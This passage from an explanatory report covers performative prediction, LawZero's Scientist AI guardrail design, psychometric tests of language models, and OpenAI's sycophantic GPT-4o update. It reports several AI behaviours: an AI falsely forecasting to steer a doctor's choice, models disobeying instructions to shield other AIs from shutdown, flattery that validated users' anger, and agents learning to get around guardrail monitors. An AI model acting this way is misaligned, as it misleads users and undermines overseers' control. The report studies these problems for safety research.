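Later work supports some of these concerns about the counterfactual design. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) argues that a counterfactual answer describes the wrong world if the outcome depends on what the reader believes after reading it. The alternative is to ask what will happen once someone has read the answer. But this question can have several self-consistent answers, like the three in the bank example, and the paper points out that choosing among them is itself an act.

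Sometimes no unconditional forecast can be right. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of an epidemic. If the forecast chance of many infections is above 50%, the government imposes social distancing and few people are infected. If the forecast is 50% or lower, the government does nothing and many are, so every forecast is wrong. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij suggest making a separate forecast for each policy. In this example, the forecasts would be many infections without distancing and few with it. The government can read both and choose distancing without making either one false. This works when the forecasts affect infections only through the policy.

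But conditional forecasts create a new opportunity to mislead. In a medical version of an example by Othman and Sandholm, which Hudson retells, treatment X cures 50% of patients and treatment Y cures 25%. A doctor asks an AI how likely each is to work and uses the one with the higher forecast. If the AI is honest, the doctor chooses X, and the expected squared error is 0.25. If it falsely gives X a 20% chance, the doctor chooses Y, and the error is only about 0.19, because Y's outcome is easier to predict. The doctor doesn't use X, so the false forecast is never tested.

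Hudson proposes asking two or more systems and giving each one its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others. If one system steers the doctor toward the more predictable treatment, the others' scores improve as well, so it gains nothing. Hudson proves that this removes the systems' incentive to influence the choice. In a toy experiment, the method also removed manipulative behavior that a model had already learned. The main proof assumes that every system knows the true probabilities, which real models don't. Their mistakes may well be alike, since models from different companies have a high rate of shared errors.

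Predictions can also influence people without having been selected to do so. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment in which 201 people chose between taking one box and taking two, over five rounds. In each round they learned what an AI had predicted and whether it was right. When the AI always predicted two boxes, its accuracy rose over the rounds because participants increasingly took two. When it always predicted one box, its accuracy stayed about the same. According to the paper, someone who saw only the rising accuracy might mistakenly conclude that the AI was getting better at predicting people.

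## LawZero's Scientist AI: a predictor designed to have no goals

The oracle designs by Armstrong and O'Rourke assume a system that already pursues rewards, and they limit what it can gain by manipulating its readers. LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, wants to train a system that never acquires a goal. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, founded LawZero in June 2025 and calls the design Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and argues that it would be safe. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments.

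### Implicit agency

Bengio and colleagues use the term *implicit agency* for goal-directed behavior that designers never specified and may be unable to detect in a system's answers. They trace it to both stages of ordinary training. A model first learns to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals. People who fear being replaced often plead or hide things, and a model trained on such text may do the same when the conversation is about replacing it. Post-training then favors answers for their effect on raters, who may prefer flattery to the truth.

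In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio explains that he uses words like "seek" as shorthand. A trained model behaves as if rewards were still coming, and he thinks this makes its behavior predictable, whether or not it has any experiences.

In an April 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, host Rob Wiblin was surprised that Bengio put so much weight on imitation. Wiblin was more worried about the explicit training of agents. Bengio replied that models have disobeyed instructions to protect other AI systems from shutdown. He finds this hard to explain as a way of earning rewards, but easy to explain as imitation of people, who would do the same for others like themselves. This is suggestive, but comparing the same models before and after post-training would be a better test. For systems that only answer questions, the main evidence of implicit agency is flattery,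 which could also be a habit that doesn't involve predicting how the user will react. Implicit agency is therefore plausible but not established.

### One medical question, from sources to answer

Suppose a user asks whether velorin, a fictional drug, shortens colds. The training text includes an advertisement that says it does, a newspaper article that repeats the claim, and a report of a trial in which patients who took velorin recovered no faster than others.

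Before training, a program rewrites each source as a statement that is true whether or not velorin works. The advertisement becomes "The maker's website stated in 2024: velorin shortens colds." Bengio and colleagues call this kind of statement, which includes the source and date, a *communication act*. The program reserves plain factual wording for direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs, proven statements, and hypotheses whose truth the system has to estimate. The patients' recovery times would therefore be entered as facts, and the researchers' conclusion as something the researchers wrote. "Hello!" is neither true nor false, but it can be rewritten as a true record that someone said it.

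The *predictor*, a neural network, then learns to estimate P(statement | D), the probability that a statement is true given the training data D. The target is what statisticians call a Bayesian posterior. It starts from initial probabilities, which favor simple explanations, and adjusts them according to how well each explanation accounts for the data. Suppose velorin has a 20% chance of working before any evidence comes in, and that its maker would advertise it 90% of the time if it worked and 60% of the time if it didn't. After the advertisement, the probability is

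(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 27%

The newspaper only copied the advertisement, so it adds nothing. If a trial would find no benefit 10% of the time when velorin works and 80% of the time when it doesn't, the probability falls to

(0.18 × 0.1) / (0.18 × 0.1 + 0.48 × 0.8) = 0.018 / 0.402 ≈ 4.5%

A thousand more copies of the advertisement would leave the figure at 4.5%, but could make a model that imitates text more likely to repeat the claim. Wiblin objected that current models rarely endorse conspiracy theories, however often people repeat them. Bengio agreed, but thinks models still pick up biases that most people share.

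Nobody can do this calculation exactly for every possible explanation of the data, so the network only approximates it. Suppose its quick answer about velorin is 15%. A second component, the *explainer*, proposes intermediate statements that bear on the question, such as "The trial used too low a dose." The predictor might give that statement a 25% chance, and give velorin a 12% chance of working if the dose was too low and 2% if it wasn't. The answer is then

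0.25 × 0.12 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 4.5%

In practice, the system would average over several sets of such statements and could show them to the user with the answer. During training, the explainer must also propose "velorin shortens colds" as a possible reason for the advertisement. This makes the predictor estimate whether the claim itself is true, even in fields where the data contain only what people have said.

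Finally, the scaffold decides whether to release the 4.5%. It asks the same predictor how likely a specified harm is if the system answers and if it doesn't. This check is called the *guardrail*, and it compares the two chances as log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose the designers allow an increase of less than 0.5. If the risk of serious injury is 0.1% either way, the increase is zero and the user gets the answer. Another user might ask whether five grams of velorin would kill someone without leaving a trace. If answering would raise the risk from 0.1% to 2%, the increase is

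ln(0.02 / 0.98) − ln(0.001 / 0.999) ≈ −3.9 + 6.9 = 3.0

and the scaffold returns "no prediction".

The guardrail compares the risk of harm from giving an answer with the risk from giving none, so it works best where giving no answer is safe. If a person with a severe allergic reaction faces a 10% risk of harm without an answer, a useless answer that leaves the risk at 10% would pass. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such cases need a separate analysis.

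### Training that ignores consequences

*Consequence invariance* means that training must not reward, penalize or select a predictor based on the effects its answers would have. The predictor may still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. But developers must not choose between two versions by checking whose forecasts came true after release, a form of selection Hudson described as a risk. If thousands of people stop buying velorin because of the system's answer, developers may include that fact in the data for a later training run, but they must not use it to adjust the current predictor. When several forecasts would each be self-fulfilling, the scaffold chooses among them by an explicit rule that people can audit, such as taking the one with the lowest predicted harm.

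The paper also gives a mathematical version, based on symmetry. If two futures were equally likely at the start, swapping them should make no difference to how training treats a predictor. In one example, a counter moves up or down by one at each step, and the published chance of "up" becomes the real chance, as long as it is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is accurate, so a predictor could steer the counter without being wrong. To bring the counter to +10, the predictor could publish a 75% chance of "up" whenever the counter is below 10 and a 25% chance whenever it is above.

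A predictor with the required symmetry can't do this. If it gives "up" a 75% chance at +3, it must give "down" a 75% chance at −3, which leads away from +10. It could still keep the counter near 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They require the symmetry only of the training process and its objective, because a half-trained predictor will make lopsided errors. They also admit that the symmetry is hard to verify by watching a system's behavior.

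### Why a dangerous predictor should be rare

Even if training never rewards harm, it might produce a dangerous predictor by accident. The paper's example is a guardrail that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. For the chatbot to do severe harm to 100 healthy users, the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 important replies to each of them. That makes 10,000 errors, all in the same direction. If 1% of predictors made any one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors that made all of them would be

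0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000

Bengio and colleagues call this an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. Many errors can have one cause. If a predictor wrongly learned that encouraging replies are always harmless, that one mistake might cause all 10,000 errors, so the share could be much closer to 1% than to 10^−20,000. They argue that broad errors tend to raise the *loss*, the measure of distance from the Bayesian answer that training is designed to reduce. If so, training would do more to correct a mistake that affects many of the training questions than one that affects only a few.

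The theorem itself is short:

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If randomly initialized networks are grouped by loss, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a group. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million at every step of training. With the same R and a C of one billion, the limit is 100% and the theorem gives no protection.

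The proof takes only a few lines; the hard part is showing that C and R are small. C should be small because of consequence invariance. Without a signal that points toward harmful outcomes, training could favor dangerous predictors only through accidental correlations. R should be small because so many errors would have to line up. Neither argument is a proof, and nobody can compute C or R in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors with similar losses would disprove a claim that R is small, but failing to find any would not confirm it.

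In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio described the guarantee as protection against anything a randomly initialized network could do only by incredible luck. The theorem also requires dangerous predictors to be rare among random networks that happen to be as accurate as a trained one. Such networks are so unusual that nobody could collect a sample of them by chance.

The safety case also depends on these assumptions:

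| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Only the exact Bayesian answers give zero loss | Another predictor fits the training objective equally well |
| The initial probabilities and the data are neutral | Someone selects data to steer the answers |
| The guardrail would be safe if it used the exact Bayesian probabilities | The data say nothing about a hazard, or many small risks add up |
| Training multiplies the dangerous share by at most C | Something that training favors happens to go with danger |

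Small risks can add up because the guardrail checks one answer at a time. Ten answers that each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.4 would all pass a limit of 0.5, but together they could raise the risk from 0.1% to about 5%.

The paper also offers a weaker result that doesn't use C, for readers who doubt that C is small. As the predictor's answers get closer to the exact Bayesian answers, the whole system becomes as safe as a guardrail that used the exact answers. But this doesn't show how close a real predictor would get, or whether it would be safe on the way there.

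### What the argument leaves out

Bengio and colleagues specify what the program that rewrites sources must achieve, but not how to build it. This is a large gap because someone has to decide what counts as a measurement. If the velorin researchers invented their recovery times, the data would present a falsehood as fact. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a small percentage of errors should make little difference, and that scientific observations might need their own format.

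The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes either. In the paper, an "honest" answer depends only on the starting probabilities, the form of the model and the data, not on the answer's possible effects. Suppose velorin causes rare liver damage that no source mentions. The predictor could honestly call it safe, and patients would be harmed. The theorem's test for a dangerous predictor would also miss this, because it uses the same Bayesian probabilities, which give no warning of the damage.

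The proof also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, trick questions written to defeat the guardrail, groups of interacting predictors, or agents built on the predictor. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's announcement of the paper, describes it as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

### Can it learn facts that nobody has verified?

The data would contain many verified facts about mathematics and computer programs, but few about politics or psychology. Bengio says the system needs some verified facts for training. Their main purpose is to teach the system the difference between "X" and "someone claimed X", so that people can later use the factual form to ask about anything.

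Wiblin could imagine this working well in new fields or "completely falling apart". Bengio replied that the predictor would fail by being unsure and giving probabilities far from 0 and 1, much like the cautious System B. This assumes that the predictor can recognize when a field is unfamiliar. The paper proves that, with enough training, the predictor will rarely be confident where the exact Bayesian answer is uncertain, but the proof assumes that the predictor gets ever closer to the Bayesian answers on the questions people ask.

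A related objection is that a network could contain knowledge that its outputs never express. Researchers call the problem of extracting it *eliciting latent knowledge*. Bengio and colleagues reply that the explainer must state its intermediate claims in ordinary language, and that the predictor's probabilities for those claims determine the final answer. A plausible explanation that doesn't support its conclusion would therefore raise the loss. They accept that this solves only part of the problem, because some beliefs may not be expressible in language. If a hidden goal operated through such beliefs, serious harm would still require many coordinated errors, so this reply also depends on the rarity argument.

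Branwen's argument that agents learn more because they can choose what to investigate also applies to Scientist AI. Bengio answers that a good predictor can estimate how much an experiment would reduce uncertainty, so a scaffold could use it to choose experiments and screen out harmful ones. The predictor could also learn from records of what other agents did and what happened next. These methods would give it much of the benefit of acting, but a scaffold that chose experiments would be an agent.

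### Turning the predictor into an agent

Wiblin had thought the central idea was that Scientist AI was not an agent. In the April interview, Bengio said that he had focused too much on this when presenting the design, and that the next step after the guardrail is to build an agent from the same predictor. A scaffold could use the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal without causing harm, and then choose the best one.

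In the Leeds example, suppose the predictor gives the traveler a 60% chance of catching the train if the reply is 22:15, the true time, and a 90% chance if the reply is 22:05. Both forecasts can be honest, but a scaffold that picks the reply with the highest chance of success will return 22:05, which is false. To keep the whole system honest, its designers would have to add a rule against false replies.

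Bengio believes that an agent could keep the same kind of guarantee if developers trained it and its guardrail together, as one network, and did not push the agent's choices into areas where the guardrail is uncertain. An agent trained separately might learn to exploit the guardrail's mistakes. He calls a fully adversarial contest between the two "hopeless", because no guardrail is perfect. LawZero plans to use its predictor first as a guardrail that checks the actions of other companies' agents. If those companies train their agents while the guardrail is in place, the agents could learn to get around it. Bengio's partial answer is to have the predictor estimate its own reliability and reject actions it can't judge well.

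The label "non-agentic" therefore fits the predictor and the way LawZero plans to train it, but not every system that contains it. Bengio describes the guardrail as "a kind of agentic thing", since it decides what to release to avoid harm. In a non-technical overview of the design, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues argue that agency depends on affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence, each a matter of degree. Scientist AI limits affordances and goal-directedness, but a scaffold can add both back, much as Watson's strategy program turned a question-answering core into a game player. The advantage of the design is that people can read the goal in the scaffold's code instead of looking for it inside a neural network, though how much that helps depends on who writes and who checks the scaffold.

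### Cost, timing and results

In his written summary of the interview, Wiblin reports two criticisms without naming the critics. One is that the approach would be less technically solid in practice. The other is that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter, because leading models are improving so fast and are so expensive to match.

Cost is a serious obstacle. The mathematical guarantee requires training a model from scratch, which Bengio expects to cost billions of dollars at full scale. By April, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy, and he expected governments to bring the total into the hundreds of millions. He says a guardrail needs less computing power than an agent because it specializes in predicting harm. But he warns that an agent could outwit a less capable monitor, so the savings may be limited.

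Bengio also expects the design to reason better than current models. Wiblin doubted this because, if so, companies would have good reason to invest in it. Bengio replied that companies had not yet seen the mathematics, and that competition keeps them focused on small improvements to existing methods. The mathematics has been public since July.

On timing, Bengio wants a plan that produces something useful at every stage, starting with a guardrail that may not meet all the theorem's conditions. He also says that even a 1% chance of catastrophe justifies trying several approaches. That is a good reason to fund the research, but the results may still come too late.

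LawZero plans to train small models, with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It also plans to continue training larger existing models on rewritten data, which is much cheaper but gives up the guarantee. Both experiments are meant to show that honesty improves without a loss of ability. Measuring ability has already proved difficult in early work, because most of the open models that LawZero tried did worse on standard tests after even a little extra training of any kind. Bengio suspects that their developers had fitted them too closely to those tests, so a lower score may be weak evidence about the new method.

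LawZero does not appear to have published results from a trained Scientist AI since the July paper. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components. According to Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

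## Personality questionnaires given to language models

Bengio and colleagues worry that a model can pick up goals from human text without anyone intending it. One way to look for such goals, or for any lasting character, is to ask the model about itself, and researchers have done this with the questionnaires that psychologists give to people.

A model's answers to a personality questionnaire might support any of three claims, that it describes itself consistently, that it behaves consistently, or that it has goals. Each claim needs its own evidence. A model can describe itself the same way every time and still behave in ways that don't match the description, and even consistent behavior may have a cause other than a goal.

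### From a statement to a score

The best-known questionnaires measure the "Big Five" traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (roughly, a tendency to worry). In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) told models to rate each of a series of statements with a single number from 1 ("disagree strongly") to 5 ("agree strongly"). The score for a trait is the average of the answers to its statements. Agreeing with "I worry about things" raises the neuroticism score. Some statements are *reverse-keyed*, meaning that agreement counts against the trait. "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed for neuroticism, so an answer of 4 becomes 6 − 4 = 2 before averaging.

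*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) judges such tests by reliability and validity. A test is reliable if its scores stay the same when nothing relevant has changed, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. For example, shoe size is a very reliable measurement in adults, but it is not a valid test of kindness.

A simple check of reliability is to reverse the order of the options:

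| Number | Usual order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disagree strongly | Agree strongly |
| 2 | Disagree a little | Agree a little |
| 3 | Neither | Neither |
| 4 | Agree a little | Disagree a little |
| 5 | Agree strongly | Disagree strongly |

Suppose a model answers "4" to "I worry about things" whether the answer options are in the usual order or reversed. In the usual order, 4 means it agrees a little and scores 4 for neuroticism, but in the reversed order the same answer means it disagrees a little and scores 2.

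Jung and colleagues tried this on 17 models with tests of sexism, racism and morality. In the worst case, Qwen 2.5 7B kept the same opinion on only 19% of the statements about sexism. The models coped much better with rewording, where most were about as consistent as people. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found a similar problem in larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 survey questions such as how important religion is. Reversing the options, or asking for the words of an option instead of its number, often moved the average answer by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey. (The change from 4 to 2 in the example would be 0.5 on the same scale.)

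The order of the questions can matter too. In *CAPE* (2025), reordering them changed the Big Five profiles of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B but hardly affected two older GPT models. One precaution is to give every item with its answer options in both orders, as *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) does.

### A habit that looks like a trait

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used reverse-keyed items to separate a trait from a *response bias*, a preference for one end of the scale whatever the statement. With a midpoint of 3, their estimates are

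trait = 3 + (forward − reverse) / 2

response bias = (forward + reverse) / 2 − 3

where "forward" and "reverse" are the average answers to the two kinds of item. Four invented respondents show how this works:

| | "I worry about things" | "I keep my cool" | Trait | Response bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious person | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Calm person | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Model that favors high numbers | 4 | 4 | 3 | +1 |
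| Model that favors low numbers | 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

A researcher would call a model that favors high numbers anxious if the questionnaire contained only statements about worrying, and calm if it contained only statements about keeping cool.

If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those who agree more with the forward items should agree less with the reverse ones. For neuroticism, the correlation between the two was −0.82 among 20,993 people who took a 300-item Big Five test and +0.68 among 56 models. Meyer and colleagues use the formula (1 + ρ) / 2 to convert a correlation ρ into the share of the differences between respondents that comes from response bias, which gives 9% for the people and 84% for the models. Across all five traits, the share was 9 to 16% for people and 81 to 90% for models.

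The same habit can make a poor test look reliable. A model that favors high numbers gives high answers to every forward-keyed item, so the items seem to agree with one another. On tests with few or no reverse-keyed items, Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of this agreement, was 0.85 to 0.96, which psychologists would normally read as a sign of a coherent trait. On balanced tests it fell to about zero. Tasks that had models choose between gambles had the same problem, because some models preferred an option for its label or position.

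The ten commercial models, which included versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude, had less response bias than the open models. Their bias was about the same as the typical person's for agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as large for openness and extraversion. Ten models are too few for firm conclusions, and much stronger models have come out since.

This analysis looks at differences between models, so it could miss a trait that all of them share, such as agreeableness if every developer trained for it equally. However, most of the models scored near the midpoint on every trait, which makes a strong shared trait less likely.

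Meyer and colleagues found that each model's response bias was fairly steady within one kind of test, so the bias is not random noise. Some models leaned toward high numbers and others toward low ones, so a general tendency to agree does not explain it. A steady preference for high numbers on unrelated questions fits this report's definition of a personality, though users mean something else when they call a chatbot cautious or chatty.

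### Self-description and conduct

Jung and colleagues compared models' test scores with their behavior on ordinary tasks. The models wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighborhoods to Black and white house-hunters, and gave advice on moral dilemmas. The scores passed one common check of validity, since models that scored higher for sexism also tended to score higher for racism, as people do. But the scores were a poor guide to behavior, and for both sexism and racism, models with lower scores tended to behave worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score, but its letters for women were full of words about warmth and generosity, which can count against a candidate for a management job.

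Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements about women or Black people trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not. But they used only one task for each trait, and counting stereotyped words is a rough way to measure sexism.

Han and colleagues studied the gap in more detail, with 18 models. Six had only learned to predict text, six were the same models after post-training, and six were larger post-trained models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model answered every item 27 times, three times for each combination of three system prompts and three temperatures.

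Post-training significantly reduced the variation in scores for four of the Big Five traits and for self-regulation, a measure of self-control, but not for agreeableness. The paper gives the reduction as 40 to 45% in one place and 60 to 66% in another. The post-trained models also described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic. The reduced variation supports the claim that the models' self-descriptions are stable, but only under changes of temperature and system prompt, and a model that always answered "4" would also give stable scores.

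The researchers then gave the 12 post-trained models tasks adapted from psychology. In a card game, the model was told that a bad card would lose points and end the game, then chose how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over. In a test of sycophancy, it answered a moral dilemma with yes or no, then was given the dilemma again with a user arguing for the opposite answer. Other tasks measured stereotyping, overconfidence, and whether the model reported the same confidence in its answer when shown that answer again.

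Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction that research on people would predict, compared with 50% expected by chance. Larger models did somewhat better, with 64% of all links in the expected direction for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3-235B. Only the Qwen result was clearly better than chance, and with 12 models tested, one such result could be luck.

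Assigning a persona widened the gap between models' questionnaire answers and their behavior. Han and colleagues told models to play a character who was, for example, agreeable, supportive and compassionate, then tried to infer from the results which models had received this instruction. An agreeableness score one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds that a model had received it by about 52 (e^3.95). The same increase in sycophancy in the moral dilemmas multiplied the odds by about 1.03 (e^0.03), too little to help identify the persona. Another wording of the persona had a small but detectable effect on sycophancy. A disciplined, persistent persona likewise raised reported self-control without reliably changing the number of cards a model turned over.

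The card game may not be a good test of character. The prompt told models to maximize their total points, so a model that worked out the best number of cards would choose that number with or without a persona. Comparing models with people also sets a difficult standard, because broad traits only weakly predict particular actions in humans too.

### When self-reports do predict behavior

The same seven researchers and a new colleague took up that last point in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026). They note that in people, the correlation between a broad trait and a specific action rarely exceeds about 0.20. Asking what someone intends to do in a particular situation predicts the action much better, with an average correlation of about 0.47. This approach comes from the Theory of Planned Behavior in psychology. For the card game, it means asking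 whether the language model intends to turn over cards carefully in that game, instead of whether it is generally cautious.

The earlier study had also put the questionnaire and the tasks in separate conversations. Kocielnik and colleagues compared this with putting both in one conversation, so that the model's input during the task included its answers about itself. They tested 11 models on four tasks. In the next table, 1 means a perfect match, 0 no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse relationship. The last column shows whether the model behaved similarly with and without the questionnaire in the same conversation.

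| Task | Self-report and behavior, same conversation | Self-report and behavior, separate conversations | Behavior in one setup and the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

Within one conversation, the average correlation for the first three tasks was 0.40, close to the human figure, but only when the questions were specific. Big Five scores predicted almost nothing even in the same conversation. Of 88 correlations, three were significant, and two of those had the wrong sign.

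The sycophancy result shows why giving the questionnaire and the task in the same conversation can mislead. When a questionnaire asked models to evaluate a way of behaving, they tended to adopt it in the task that followed, without being told to. When the questionnaire was in a separate conversation, the correlation between their answers and their behavior disappeared. Models still described themselves fairly consistently, but their tendency to give in to the user was unrelated to their tendency in the shared conversation. For Qwen3-235B, the best performer in the earlier study, the correlation across all the tasks fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation.

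The implicit-bias task asked models to assign words to social groups. The more strongly a model said it intended to avoid bias, the more stereotyped its choices tended to be. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected this inverse relationship, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same pattern. A steady inverse relationship is still useful for prediction, but anyone who took the model's description of itself at face value would predict the opposite of its behavior.

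Assigning the models 30 varied personas made their self-descriptions more consistent between conversations in three-quarters of the cases. But it did not restore the link between self-report and behavior in any model that had lost it, and for honesty the correlation between the two fell from 0.53 to 0.38.

Together, the two studies suggest that a developer who wants to know how a model will handle risky investments should ask it about risky investments, in a separate conversation from the test, and then compare its answers with what it does. A general description of the model's character is almost no use.

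They also show that a model can behave consistently without describing itself accurately. The pattern of stereotyped choices was almost identical in both setups (0.98), while sycophancy changed completely. Some of the best evidence of stable behavior comes from outside questionnaires, such as the wide gap between models in how readily they declined to answer Wei and colleagues' factual questions. A model can have such habits even if its individual answers vary a good deal, as ChatGPT's did when questions were repeated.

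### From choices to preferences

A model that describes its own character badly, as many people do, might still have goals. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) therefore asked models to choose between states of the world instead of rating themselves. They used 500 short descriptions, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, or a 10% fall in global poverty. Each question offered two of these as options A and B, and the model had to answer with one letter. They tested 23 models, usually with ten answers to each question.

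From these choices they estimated a *utility* for each outcome, a number that is higher the more the model favors it. Because answers vary, each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the chance that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a kayak has an average utility of 1, ten dollars has 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the kayak Φ(1) ≈ 84% of the time.

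Utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately, and they would not predict haphazard choices well. Larger models also made fewer contradictory cycles, such as choosing a kayak over a horse, a horse over a parrot and a parrot over a kayak. For the largest models, these cycles appeared in less than 1% of the sampled sets of three options, compared with 25% if every choice were a coin toss. The rankings for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini changed little when the researchers translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors or relabeled the options.

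This method deals with position bias better than most questionnaires. When two outcomes were close, GPT-4o often chose A whichever outcome it stood for, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often chose B. Mazeika and colleagues asked every question in both orders and averaged the answers, so a model that always chose A counted as choosing each outcome half the time. They interpret choosing the same letter in both orders as the model's way of expressing indifference. The averaged choices fit the utilities better, but that would also happen if the preference for A were just a habit like those Meyer and colleagues found.

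Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's choices implied that about ten lives in the United States were worth one in Japan. Khan and colleagues suspected that this result depended on forcing the model to choose. For every pair among 11 countries, they asked GPT-4o to compare saving one person from the first country with saving one person from the second. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, it favored some countries over others, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found. When they added "no preference" as a middle option, GPT-4o chose it every time.

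The arithmetic behind the ten-to-one figure also makes it less dramatic. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to each country, in which the utility of saving N lives is a × ln N + b. If a is the same for both countries, ten American lives equal one Japanese life when

b(Japan) − b(US) = a × ln 10 ≈ 2.3a

If a is small, meaning the number of lives hardly affects the model's choices, even a slight preference for one country produces a large exchange rate. A ratio of ten may therefore reflect the model's poor sensitivity to the number of lives as much as a strong preference between nationalities.

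The two results are compatible. When GPT-4o is forced to choose, it breaks ties in a repeatable way, which could matter if a company used it to rank people without allowing ties. This tendency disappears when the model can give a neutral answer. That doesn't prove GPT-4o values all lives equally, because post-training would be likely to encourage it to answer "no preference" anyway. Khan and colleagues stress that their experiments are limited and that preferences may be stable in some narrower circumstances.

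### From preferences to goals

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models have value systems that may guide what they do. A consistent ranking is not enough to show this, because a table of cities by population also contains no cycles, yet it involves no goal of making any city bigger.

For more direct evidence, the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting from a particular museum the model would save from a fire, and compared the replies with the utilities from its forced choices. The largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time. The researchers could also predict the utilities from a model's internal activity, more accurately in larger models. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly from 73.2% to 90.6%. Before training, the model named the top option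 in its old ranking in 36.6% of its replies to open questions. After training, it named the top option in its new ranking in 30.0%. This suggests that forced choices and free replies draw on something in common, though the link was weak in this small model.

All of this is evidence that a model's answers about preferences are consistent with one another. Consistency is not enough to pass the test proposed by Kenton and colleagues, which is that an agent would behave differently if its actions affected the world differently. One forced choice was between saving a child from a terminal illness and saving OpenAI's model weights from deletion. The model's answer had no effect on either outcome, so it can't show whether the model would act to bring one about.

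## ChatGPT's flattering update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The update made the model noticeably *sycophantic*: it told users what they wanted to hear at the expense of what was true or useful. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

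OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. Late on Sunday, it responded to problems with the update by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### What changed in training

OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The second, dated 2 May, gave more detail. In the last part of post-training, several *reward signals* score the model's answers. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

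An invented example shows how this can happen. A user asks for an opinion on a poor business plan, and training compares two replies:

| | Main signal | User ratings | Total if ratings count for 10% | Total if ratings count for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid reply | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Flattering reply | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

The scores in the first two columns stay the same, but the flattering reply wins once user ratings count for more than a third of the total.

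OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and neither account compares the updated model with a version trained without the ratings. The added rating signal is therefore a likely cause, but OpenAI hasn't shown how much of the change it produced.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the positive results, which it later called the wrong decision. The user trial didn't help because a trial that measures whether people like the answers will tend to favor a model that flatters them.

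OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over personality problems, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to offer a choice of personalities, one of which later caused a much stranger problem.

### How a text predictor gets a character

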